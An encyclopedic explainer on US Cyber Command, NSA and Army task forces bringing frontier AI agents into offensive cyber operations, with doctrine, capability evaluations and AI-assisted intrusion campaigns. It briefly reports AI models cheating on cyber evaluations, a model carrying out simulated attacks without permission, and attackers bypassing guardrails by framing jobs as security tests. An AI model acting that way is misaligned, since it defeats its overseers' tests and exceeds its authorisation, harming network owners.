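# Offensive AI task forces in military cyber commands

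## Cyber commands and offensive operations

A cyber command is a military headquarters that runs defensive and offensive operations in computer networks. Some are now setting up small groups to bring frontier models (the most capable general AI models available at a given time) into their hacking operations. These are usually called task forces, meaning single-purpose groups staffed from existing organisations. The best-documented cases are American. In May 2026, the press reported on a joint task force of US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service. Army Cyber Command had begun building AI agents under its own Task Force Lexington a month earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

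In the 2000s, one joint task force defended the US military's networks while a separate component command handled offence, and both answered to Strategic Command. In June 2009, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, which absorbed both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). Since 2018, Cyber Command has been a unified combatant command, on the same level as the headquarters that run American operations in Europe or the Pacific.

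### Three kinds of operation

American officers take their vocabulary from joint doctrine, the guidance shared by the armed services. The latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018). The Pentagon revised it in December 2022 but did not publish the new version, so DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) relied on a copy. The revision seems to keep the basic scheme, since the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), which cites it, lists the same three kinds of operation.

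Most of a cyber command's work is setting up, configuring, patching and maintaining the military's own networks, without any particular enemy in mind. Defensive operations start when a specific threat has got past the security measures or is about to. Specialists then hunt for the intruder inside the network, isolate the affected machines and restore them. Offensive operations project power in and through foreign networks, for example by disrupting or destroying a system there.

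Under the 2018 doctrine, a defensive mission can include "response actions", which take place outside the defended network without the permission of the affected system's owner. These actions normally happen in foreign networks, and some may amount to a use of force, with physical damage. Breaking into a foreign computer therefore counts as defence if the purpose is to stop an attack that is under way or imminent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff are explicit that the category depends only on the intent of the authority giving the order, not on the techniques, unit or tools. A single order may have both offensive and defensive objectives. Calling a programme defensive therefore describes its purpose but gives little information about what the operators will do.

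### Attack and espionage

Doctrine also divides operators' actions in foreign networks into cyberspace attack and exploitation. An attack creates a noticeable loss of function. Operators may degrade a system by some percentage, disrupt it completely for a limited time, or destroy it beyond repair. They may also manipulate it so that the network appears to work normally while false data cause trouble in the physical world. Exploitation covers everything else: gaining and keeping access, moving to a useful position, collecting information, finding flaws, and placing tools for later use.

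Exploitation in this sense is broader than cyber espionage, which means entering a network to collect information without damaging it. Soldiers preparing an attack also exploit networks, and for most of the operation they do the same things as spies.

In his *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), dated 28 April, the Army general who heads Cyber Command described to the Senate Committee on Armed Services Chinese efforts to "burrow into" the systems of American critical infrastructure and take up positions there for an attack in a crisis. He named no particular victim, but if the target were an electricity company, the intruder would find a way in, make sure of being able to return, work out which machines control the supply, and stay hidden. An analyst who only wanted to know how the American grid works would need to do all of this, and so would an officer planning to cut the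 power during a war. Until the intruder sends a command to switch something off, the company's engineers would find much the same traces in either case and have to guess at the motive.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to use the neutral phrase "malicious cyberspace activity" for what adversaries do, because the adversary's intent may not be known with certainty. Rudd's statement is an assessment of intent by an official with access to classified intelligence, and outsiders can't check it from anything he published. Foreign governments that find American operators in their networks have the same difficulty judging American intent.

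Using a tool that relies on a flaw in the target may also reveal how the tool works, and then it may not work again. A commander with hidden access to an enemy network thus has a reason to keep listening rather than attack. The older doctrine already required "careful consideration of projected effects" and of foreign policy before any offensive operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* (2014).

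### How the United States organises its cyber forces

Cyber Command has its headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland. For the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon asked Congress for $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, of which $4.1 billion would go to the command. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, and both names turn up in the documents.)

The command's operational arm is the Cyber Mission Force, which the Pentagon began to build in 2012. It reached full strength in 2018 with 133 teams and about 6,200 people, and in 2022 the Pentagon gained authority for up to 14 more teams. The teams come in four types:

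| Type of team | What it does | Kind of operation it normally carries out |
|---|---|---|
| National Mission Team | Watches adversaries, blocks their attacks, and manoeuvres in foreign networks to defeat them | Defensive response actions outside US networks |
| Combat Mission Team | Conducts cyber operations for the regional and other combatant commands | Offensive |
| Cyber Protection Team | Defends military networks and hunts for intruders in them | Defence inside the network |
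| Support Team | Supplies analysis, languages, tool development and planning | Assists National and Combat Mission Teams |

National Mission Teams belong to the Cyber National Mission Force, a subordinate command that defends the country against foreign hackers. It has about 2,000 military, civilian and contractor staff in 39 teams and six task forces, according to DVIDS's *Cyber National Mission Force conducts change of command* (2026), a notice from the military's own media service. Rudd reported more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions in 2025, in which the force's staff looked for intruders on partner countries' networks with those countries' agreement. The force also houses an AI Task Force. A second subordinate command, the Department of War Cyber Defense Command, operates and defends the military's own networks.

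The personnel come from the armed services, each of which has its own cyber headquarters: Army Cyber Command, the Navy's Fleet Cyber Command, Air Forces Cyber (which is also the 16th Air Force) and Marine Corps Forces Cyberspace Command. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the commander of each also leads a Joint Force Headquarters-Cyber and in that role directs joint teams in support of other combatant commands. The same officer therefore looks after one service's network and runs joint operations, some of them offensive.

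Army Cyber Command is an example of this mixed portfolio. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says its missions are to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", which is close to the doctrine's three categories. Besides its share of the Cyber Mission Force, it has the 11th Cyber Battalion, which sends small teams into the field with ground troops to work on networks and radio signals. The Army expects to start forming an identical second battalion within a couple of months, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up second expeditionary cyber battalion in coming months* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has mapped the many cyber units that the services also keep outside Cyber Command. However, Cyber Command owns the offensive capabilities, whichever service supplies the operators.

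The NSA shares the Fort Meade site. It collects signals intelligence by intercepting foreign communications, and it protects the government's most sensitive systems. The same general, currently Rudd, directs the NSA and commands Cyber Command. Officials call this the dual-hat arrangement, and Congress has debated it since 2010. The two organisations also pool staff at times. Mediafax's *Ordin fără precedent înaintea alegerilor din SUA*, a Romanian summary of CNN reporting, reports that a joint Election Security Group exchanged intelligence and launched counterattacks against foreign trolls for each national election from 2020 until at least 2024. It also describes a secret Cyber Command operation, a few weeks before the 2024 presidential vote, to disrupt Russians spreading false stories to American voters.

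This structure is still changing. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the NSA would reorganise around five mission centres, starting in October.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion generally passes through reconnaissance, access, movement and effect. During reconnaissance the intruders map the target network, learn who uses and administers it, and look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let an outsider do what the owner did not intend. The most valued are zero-days, which the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Access means getting in, often with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and then keeping the way in open. The first machine the intruders reach is seldom the one they want, so movement takes them from one to the other.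 The effect is the loss of function described above in an attack, or the copying of data in espionage.

A command can lose access to a network at any time if the owner reconfigures the relevant machines, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that tools kept in reserve may need refreshing and retesting. A command that wants the option of attacking a given network in a future crisis therefore has to keep working on the early stages of the operation, perhaps for years, even if no one ever orders the attack.

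Skilled people have been scarce in reconnaissance and exploit development. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the 16th Air Force, told a conference on Air Force technology in August 2026 that these tasks used to take months or years of dedicated intelligence work and high-level coding, and that autonomous AI agents now do them in minutes and seconds. Guzman's *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses* reports his remarks but gives no measurements to support the claim.

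Rudd told the senators that his teams meet their readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". In June 2026 the Commission on Cyber Force Generation, a project of two Washington think tanks, also found the structure of the Cyber Mission Force "insufficient". Both had an interest in these conclusions, since Rudd was addressing a committee with a say over his budget and the commission was set up to recommend how to organise a separate cyber service.

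According to the Department of Defense summary of its reform plan, CYBERCOM 2.0, operators have been rotating out of their posts after a basic qualification, so the military loses many of them to other duties at about the time they become useful. The Department of War conceded in a November 2025 release that the traditional way of supplying forces had "not met the unique requirements" of cyber operations. Assistant Secretary Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, has told the Senate that the remedy is longer tours, for instance on a National Mission Team, and careers that let people specialise.

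The Record reported that the department expects the overhaul to take several years. In October 2026, days before a new incentive pay scheme was due to start, the Pentagon let the services keep their old schemes for another year because troops were bracing for cuts. Experts quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* (2026) worried about morale.

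A headquarters in this position has an obvious interest in software that can do some of the early work. Eubank says AI agents can strengthen his workforce but will not replace it.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A model, as used here, is a program trained on very large amounts of text and code that generates more of it on request. On its own, it can suggest a command but cannot run one. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The model proposes a step, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. The connecting software, called the harness, gives the model its tools and memory and sets limits, such as which networks the agent may reach and which steps need a person's approval. Two teams can build quite different agents from the same model by using different harnesses.

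Task Force Lexington began with agents for a few jobs, including exploitation analyst and data engineer. Army Cyber Command has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, MeriTalk reported in October 2026. At the event MeriTalk covered, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, referred to AI as "SI", short for "super intelligence". This has been the Trump administration's official term for AI since autumn 2026, and government documents use it regardless of how capable a system is.

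## What frontier AI can do in an offensive cyber operation

A command that gives such agents to its offensive teams could complete all or part of an operation faster, work on more networks at once with the same staff, or ease its shortage of experts by letting people with ordinary training do work that used to need a specialist. These gains don't always come together. A team that keeps hidden access to a power grid for years, in case of a war, gains little from finishing one stage in an hour instead of a week, but it would gain a lot from holding access to five grids with the same ten people.

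### Where AI could help

Much of reconnaissance consists of reading lists of machines, public documents, and records of who administers what. Agents can do this for many targets at once, so the likely gain is scale. For gaining access, a capable model would mainly relieve the shortage of people who can write exploits. Once inside a network, intruders make a long series of small decisions, each of which depends on the result of the previous step. An agent can save time by acting on each result without waiting for an analyst to read it.

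The gain at the final stage is less clear. A spy service could use models to translate and sort the files it has copied. In an attack, the hard part is often deciding which system to disrupt and when, and predicting the effect on others that share the network, such as a hospital. A faster agent does not settle those questions.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). Of the account holders, 560 had used AI to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malware, but only 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Over the year, attackers shifted towards using AI after entering a network. Its use to find valid accounts inside a victim's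 network rose by 8.9%, while its use to write messages that trick people into letting an intruder in fell by 8.6%. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so using many techniques is no longer a sign of expertise.

The sample includes only cases that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to analyse. A military service that hid well, or ran a model on its own machines, would not appear in it.

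### Running an intrusion from start to finish

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, has published probably the most careful measurements of whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. It built a practice network called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's systems. The attack requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

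The number of steps matters because errors accumulate. An agent that got each step right 98% of the time, and could never recover from a mistake, would finish all 32 steps in about half of its attempts (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). Models that do well on short exercises can therefore fail on a long one.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and that GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI, finished in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, a gap between three and six could easily arise by chance. But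 the newer Mythos version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems and never finished it.

AISI also estimates how quickly these skills are growing, using a separate set of shorter exercises. It assigns each exercise the time a human expert would need, based on timing real experts for over a third of them and on experts' guesses for the rest. From a model's successes it then calculates the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

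Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI can't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a still faster trend, partly because it is running out of hard exercises. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it could compare results over time. A command willing to pay for more tokens would get better performance from the same models.

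OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. By late November, AISI had not listed a cyber range result for it, and AISI's only post on the model was about attacks that Astra carried out in simulations without permission.

The Cyber Weapon Index covers some more recent models. Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that sells cyber services to the US government, gives each model control of an attacking machine in a test network, without human guidance or supporting software. One score measures how far the model gets from first entry toward full administrative control, with and without a stolen login. The other measures whether it can find software flaws without seeing the source code. The index is the average of the two scores.

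Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) gave Claude Mythos the top score, 80, in its first ranking of 18 American and Chinese models. Mythos was also the only model to take full control of the network reliably. The average scores hide some important differences among lower-ranked models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 both scored 38, but Muse Spark took full control of the network and Kimi K3 did not.

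Booz Allen (2026) updated the index on 28 October to cover 30 models and now rates three of them as fully autonomous. Claude Opus 5 ranked first and took full control in every attempt. The highest Chinese score for carrying out an attack had risen from 47 to 70, compared with 86 for the highest American score.

Claude Sonnet rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness. Without one, Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet model in the ranking, had come 15th of 18. This finding about harnesses may be the most useful one for a cyber command, because many militaries could write a decent harness but few can train a frontier model.

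Booz Allen has a commercial stake in the index. It published the index alongside a new product that misleads attacking AI agents, and it claims that its methods cut such attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. It also urges the United States to build more AI agents for offensive operations, which is the kind of work contractors do. The scores deserve more trust than the company's marketing because it checked what the models achieved against network traffic and security logs instead of relying on the models' own reports. Its September forecast that most models would be able to complete a full intrusion within six months is a guess.

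Booz Allen has also tested frontier models on industrial equipment, using an imitation factory it built in a Virginia laboratory with hundreds of office and industrial devices. The models met all eight of its objectives, the last of which was to take over a robotic arm and move it, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). One model got from the outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions, as a skilled engineer could have done, but a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models but often did not stop them. The test rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before anything moved.

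### Finding unknown flaws

Most criminals don't need zero-days, because flaws that have been public for years still work, as the security writer Sanabria (2026) points out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*. As of September, he had seen no rise in the use of zero-days. A cyber command may need them, because its most valuable targets could have fixed every publicly known flaw.

In Booz Allen's tests, nearly all the leading models could find a flaw that the testers had planted in a small program, but nine frontier models scored zero on a real flaw in a large software library. One of the nine examined the right component and then dismissed it as safe. Only Anthropic's most advanced models found the real flaw, and only Mythos 5 could exploit it.

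GPT-6 Astra seems to have narrowed this gap. Irregular, a security company, evaluated the model in cooperation with OpenAI on 226 challenges that used current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular also ran simulated multi-stage operations and short tasks that each tested one skill.

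| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Operations with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular labeled the challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the "hard" ones than on the "easy" ones, so the labels are rough. The zero-days are stronger evidence. Astra found several, including one in a widely used database program that would let an intruder run commands on the server. It also found one in a common browser, though Irregular had switched off a layer of the browser's protection for that test.

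OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and execute a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. The main evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) comes from expert-led assessments, where Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer, and separately went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

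Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two companies may define "hardened" differently, or the experts who led OpenAI's assessments may have elicited more capability from the model than Irregular's automated challenges did. The "Critical" rating brought OpenAI delays and extra restrictions, so the company had some reason to assign it carefully, although the rating also advertises a powerful product. OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for approved users, so the results do not describe the public version.

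### Operations in the real world

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations around the world. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September. This is the clearest public case of a state using AI agents to spy at scale. Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on their own, which outsiders can't check. That percentage measures the amount of work, not its difficulty or importance. Choosing whom to spy on, for example, takes little time but matters a great deal. The count of 30 covers every organisation the group targeted, whether or not it got in.

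In May 2026 Dragos, which protects industrial systems, described a more modest case in Mexico, where an intruder used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several government organisations. The AI identified a management system in the water sector as a possible route to the machinery. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls. The AI built no new exploit, as Help Net Security notes, but it reduced the time and expertise the intruder needed.

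On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued a warning about ARTEX, an open-source security-testing program that attackers have used since at least August. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to an outside one such as Claude, GPT or the Chinese DeepSeek, and several agents carry out the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no visible guardrails when the operator presented the job as a security test.

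According to the FBI, some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, small groups can run several campaigns at once, and people with minimal expertise can carry out sophisticated attacks. The three-hour figure describes the fastest cases, not the average, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions that lacked basic protections such as a second login check.

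Press accounts differ on whether an attack through the software company ConnectWise gave intruders access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, that figure counts sign-in attempts. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 systems that the attackers entered, about 7% of the total. Microsoft attributes the campaign to a group aligned with China. A low success rate matters little to an attacker when each attempt costs almost nothing, but a command that needs to enter one particular network can't make up for failures by trying elsewhere.

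Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found a similar drop in the expertise required. In 2025, both novices and people with technical training struggled with the harder exercises in their study, even with eight hours and help from a frontier chatbot. RAND reports in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that users with no cyber expertise can now solve all of these exercises with AI agents. It adds that tests of attack alone don't measure any benefit to defenders from the same models. The drop in required expertise probably matters more to a criminal gang or a small state than to Cyber Command, which already has some of the world's best hackers, though too few of them.

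### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges lacked active defenders and the defensive software that companies often run, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The tests also started with the model already inside the network, and gaining access may be the hardest part of attacking a well-guarded target. Booz Allen describes its test network as defended, but its attack score depends on how far a model gets, so an easily detected intrusion can score as well as a stealthy one.

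Stealth matters more to a cyber command than to most criminals. A gang that has copied a bank's customer records loses little if the bank finds out the next day, but a military team waiting for a crisis has to stay hidden until it comes. ARTEX produces so much traffic that it may trigger alerts, according to the FBI, and relies on finishing before anyone responds. Evasion is also the skill on which Astra barely improved in Irregular's tests.

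Reliability matters more in an operation than in a test. A model that finishes 6 of 10 attempts on a cyber range gets a fresh network each time, but a failed attempt on a foreign military network may alert the owner and close the way in for good. A commander who wants a radar switched off as aircraft approach needs it to go off at that moment and needs to know that it has. Agents' own reports are a poor guide to whether an attack has worked. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents at work on its decoy systems but could not verify what they claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Test scores can also mislead. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

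Most of the tested systems were commercial, and vendors publish a good deal about how such software and equipment works. Models may also have learned about some of the flaws during training. OpenAI worried that this had helped Astra get a perfect score on one public test of exploit writing, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that became known more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on that test. None of the tests included an air defence network, which is a harder case because it may run secret software on equipment that no public document describes.

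In other respects a command could do better than the tests suggest. It can spend more on each operation, build its own harness, start from intelligence that the NSA has already collected, and put experienced operators in charge of the agents. Some models in Booz Allen's index scored low partly because they refused to attack without special authorisation from their makers, which a government customer might get. A range result is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for what a command can do.

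Access is also easier to lose once fighting starts, because the other side may disconnect networks, replace equipment or change every password. There is no publicly known case of AI causing physical damage. In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

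## The AI task forces of US Cyber Command and the NSA

A commander who wants to use frontier models in operations like these needs a contract with an AI company and people to install the model on classified machines, find out which jobs it does well, write rules for its use and train the operators. In cyber operations, the US military has given this work to task forces, a chief AI officer and a budget programme, and it now plans a new command for drones.

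### What a task force offers a commander

A permanent command is the most substantial of these options. Under a statute in the U.S. Code, *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* (2022), the President establishes Cyber Command through the Secretary of Defense. According to Rudd, Congress has also given its commander control over nearly $4 billion of the Pentagon's budget and powers to train forces and buy equipment. Abolishing such a command takes another act of Congress.

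A budget programme is a line in the Pentagon's yearly request with a stated purpose and amount. It funds contracts, and Congress can question it every year, but it has no operators. A chief AI officer works at headquarters and can set standards and argue for money, but most of the teams that would use the tools answer to other commanders.

A commander can create a task force with an order, staff it with people on loan and close it when the job is done. Rudd announced the 2026 task force in an internal email. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon has already closed one such group, Task Force Lima, which worked on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code), and replaced it with a new initiative. In April, Sutton told the House Armed Services Committee that she wanted a force able to "create and deploy purpose-built teams to meet any mission need" (*Statement by Honorable Katherine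 Sutton*, 2026).

The main advantage of a task force is speed, since the commander doesn't have to wait for a new law or the next budget. It can also bring together people from organisations that would otherwise work separately. But the units that lend staff lose them for a while, which is a problem when skilled people are already scarce. Because a task force doesn't need an outside vote, Congress and the public may hear of it late.

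### The 2024 task force and the roadmap

Cyber Command's first AI task force grew out of an order from Congress. *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022), part of the annual defence policy act, gave the head of Cyber Command and the Pentagon's chief information officer 270 days to write a five-year plan for adopting AI in the cyber forces. They had to consult the NSA, DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) and others.

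Congress required the plan to cover four subjects: protecting the department's systems with AI, using AI in "cyber effects operations", finding weaknesses in the military's own AI systems, and defending against enemies' AI attacks. The second covers attacks, so offence has been part of the official plan since December 2022, more than three years before Claude Mythos Preview.

The law also required a schedule with spending, measures of progress, a list of AI already in use, and a comparison of American and enemy efforts over five years. Congress asked for its briefing in classified form, so outsiders know the roadmap mainly through summaries. The fullest official summary, U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024), describes over 100 activities in areas such as security, national defence and contested logistics (keeping supplies moving while an enemy tries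 to stop them). The command planned to start with more than 60 pilot projects and 26 new initiatives. These counts are hard to interpret because a pilot could be a few analysts testing a search tool or a new way of breaking into networks.

General Timothy Haugh, who then headed both Cyber Command and the NSA, announced the task force in a speech in April 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom establishes AI task force*, he said that the command already used AI in operations and that the task force would move the command from "opportunistic AI application to systematic adoption". He assigned it to deliver AI to the Cyber Mission Force, set the policies and standards needed for adoption, and counter AI threats. According to the official summary, it would also lead the work of carrying out the roadmap.

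Haugh put the task force inside the Cyber National Mission Force, which he called the command's largest operational organisation. He explained in DefenseScoop's *Cybercom's AI task force housed within its elite cyber unit* (2024) that the force's commander at the time, Major General Lorna Mahlock, could turn to the AI specialists whenever she had "a hard problem". This put the people testing the tools close to the people who would use them. The first users therefore belonged to a force with a defensive mission, while the Combat Mission Teams are elsewhere in the command's structure.

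The pilots run in 90-day cycles. Staff take a commercial or government-built tool, test it at the Cyber Immersion Laboratory, and decide whether to bring it into operations. According to SC Media's *US Cyber Command launches AI cyber ops project*, the aims are better threat detection, automatic data processing and quicker decisions. The programme also pays people to curate and tag operational data in a standard format, because a model can't do much with logs that each team has labelled differently.

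Officials have revealed few results. In 2025 Morgan Adamski, Cyber Command's executive director, described a defensive use, saying that generative AI had significantly cut the time needed to check network traffic for malicious activity, according to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command integrates generative AI for enhanced cybersecurity operations*. The NSA ran its own trials in parallel. By mid-2024 it had more than 170 generative AI projects, many meant mainly to teach its staff, and over 7,000 analysts had taken part in pilots within a year, according to GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats*.

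In his April 2026 statement to the Senate, Rudd said that many of the pilots were "having operational impacts today" and that the command was using AI in collection, detection, exploitation, manoeuvre, and command and control. The mention of exploitation and manoeuvre suggests that the pilots were no longer limited to reading traffic logs, but he gave no example.

### The chief AI officer

In November 2025, Brigadier General Reid Novotny became Cyber Command's first chief of AI. The post is at headquarters, and Novotny works with the task force in the Cyber National Mission Force. His job is to bring AI into offensive and defensive operations, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

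He told Axios that his main project is infrastructure that lets operators replace one model with another. They might want "something very boutique" or even an open-source Chinese model, he said, and the system should work with either. This flexibility is useful because the best model for hacking has changed several times within a year, and a command that depended on one company would have no ready replacement if the two had a dispute, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did in 2026.

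But a harness that works well with one model may work badly with the next, so each new combination needs testing. Sutton also warned the House committee that an intruder could compromise a model at any point in its supply chain, from poisoned training data to tampering after delivery. That risk is harder to check in a foreign model whose training data is unknown. Novotny seems comfortable with some of the risk. He said at a panel that the point of the military, at some scale, was to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous".

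### The 2026 task force

Politico reported in May 2026 that Rudd had announced a second task force by email about two weeks earlier. The public details come from people familiar with the email, who spoke anonymously. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, the task force spans Cyber Command and the NSA. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center.

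The NSA set up the AI Security Center in 2023 inside its Cyber Collaboration Center, an unclassified building outside the agency's gates where it helps defence contractors protect themselves. The AI Security Center also works with the Department of Commerce to analyse what new models can do in cyber operations, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *AI, il Pentagono lavora per potenziare le operazioni cyber offensive*. Its staff therefore know how to test models and protect them from tampering, but they don't write exploits or run intrusions. It would be odd for a task force meant mainly to build attack tools to take most of its experts from there.

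The dual-hat arrangement made the task force easy to create because Rudd could assign a military leader from one organisation and specialists from the other without negotiating. Two separate chiefs would have had to agree on which staff each would lend and which networks the group could operate on.

The task force is studying how to use models from OpenAI, Google and other companies on "high-side" networks, the government networks for the most highly classified information. Commercial models normally run on a company's own servers, and customers reach them over the internet. High-side networks are closed off from the internet, so the models have to run on machines inside them, and someone has to bring in every update. The government also has to keep a model that reads secret files for one analyst from passing their contents to another who lacks permission to see them.

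The NSA and Cyber Command keep their best information about foreign networks on classified systems. An analyst can't paste a classified map of an enemy's network into a public chatbot. Without a model on the classified systems, an operator could ask AI for general help with a type of router but not for a route through that particular network. A defender with a secret report on a new intrusion method has the same problem. Installing models on these systems is therefore a first step towards using them for offense or defense.

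Claude Mythos Preview seems to have been the trigger. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities and estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months. On 14 May, Paul Lyons, Sutton's principal deputy, called this "a watershed moment for all of us", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*.

On 1 May the Pentagon also announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the latest in a series meant to put companies' AI on its classified and unclassified networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). The department therefore had suppliers by the time Rudd sent his email, but it was still unclear how people who handle the most sensitive secrets could use the products safely.

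It is unclear how the two task forces divide the work. The 2024 task force belongs to one part of Cyber Command and has no authority over the NSA's networks. This is probably one reason Rudd wanted a second one.

### Is "offensive" the right label?

The new task force's mandate is broader than offensive operations. According to a Politico passage quoted by Gizmodo, the group will study how to deploy leading models safely "in all aspects of its missions". Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models* nevertheless framed the task force as a way of turning AI into a weapon, and Cybersecurity Italia's headline also focused on offensive operations. The idea of weaponising rests largely on a comment by Charles Moore, a retired general and former deputy commander of Cyber Command, who told Politico that AI was becoming essential for "both defensive and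 offensive cyber operations". Moore was giving his view of the technology and had no part in writing the mandate.

The command's budget documents are more specific about the intended uses of AI. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* lists the purposes of the money requested for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The table below sorts these purposes and the functions named by Congress, Haugh and Rudd. The entries describe the command's AI effort as a whole, and nobody has published a comparable list for the 2026 task force.

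| Function | Character | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Developing targets and automating the planning of operations | Offensive | Budget request for 2027 |
| Exploitation and manoeuvre | Offensive or defensive, depending on the order | Rudd's statement |
| Finding and closing flaws in military networks | Defensive | Roadmap |
| Detecting intruders, and analysing malware found on hunt-forward missions | Defensive | Pilots and budget request for 2027 |
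| Countering enemies' AI | Defensive | Act of 2022 and Haugh's list |
| Tracking adversaries and supporting reconnaissance | Preparatory, for both | Budget request for 2027 |
| Tagging data, testing models, writing policy and training staff | Preparatory, for both | Both task forces' reported work and the budget requests |

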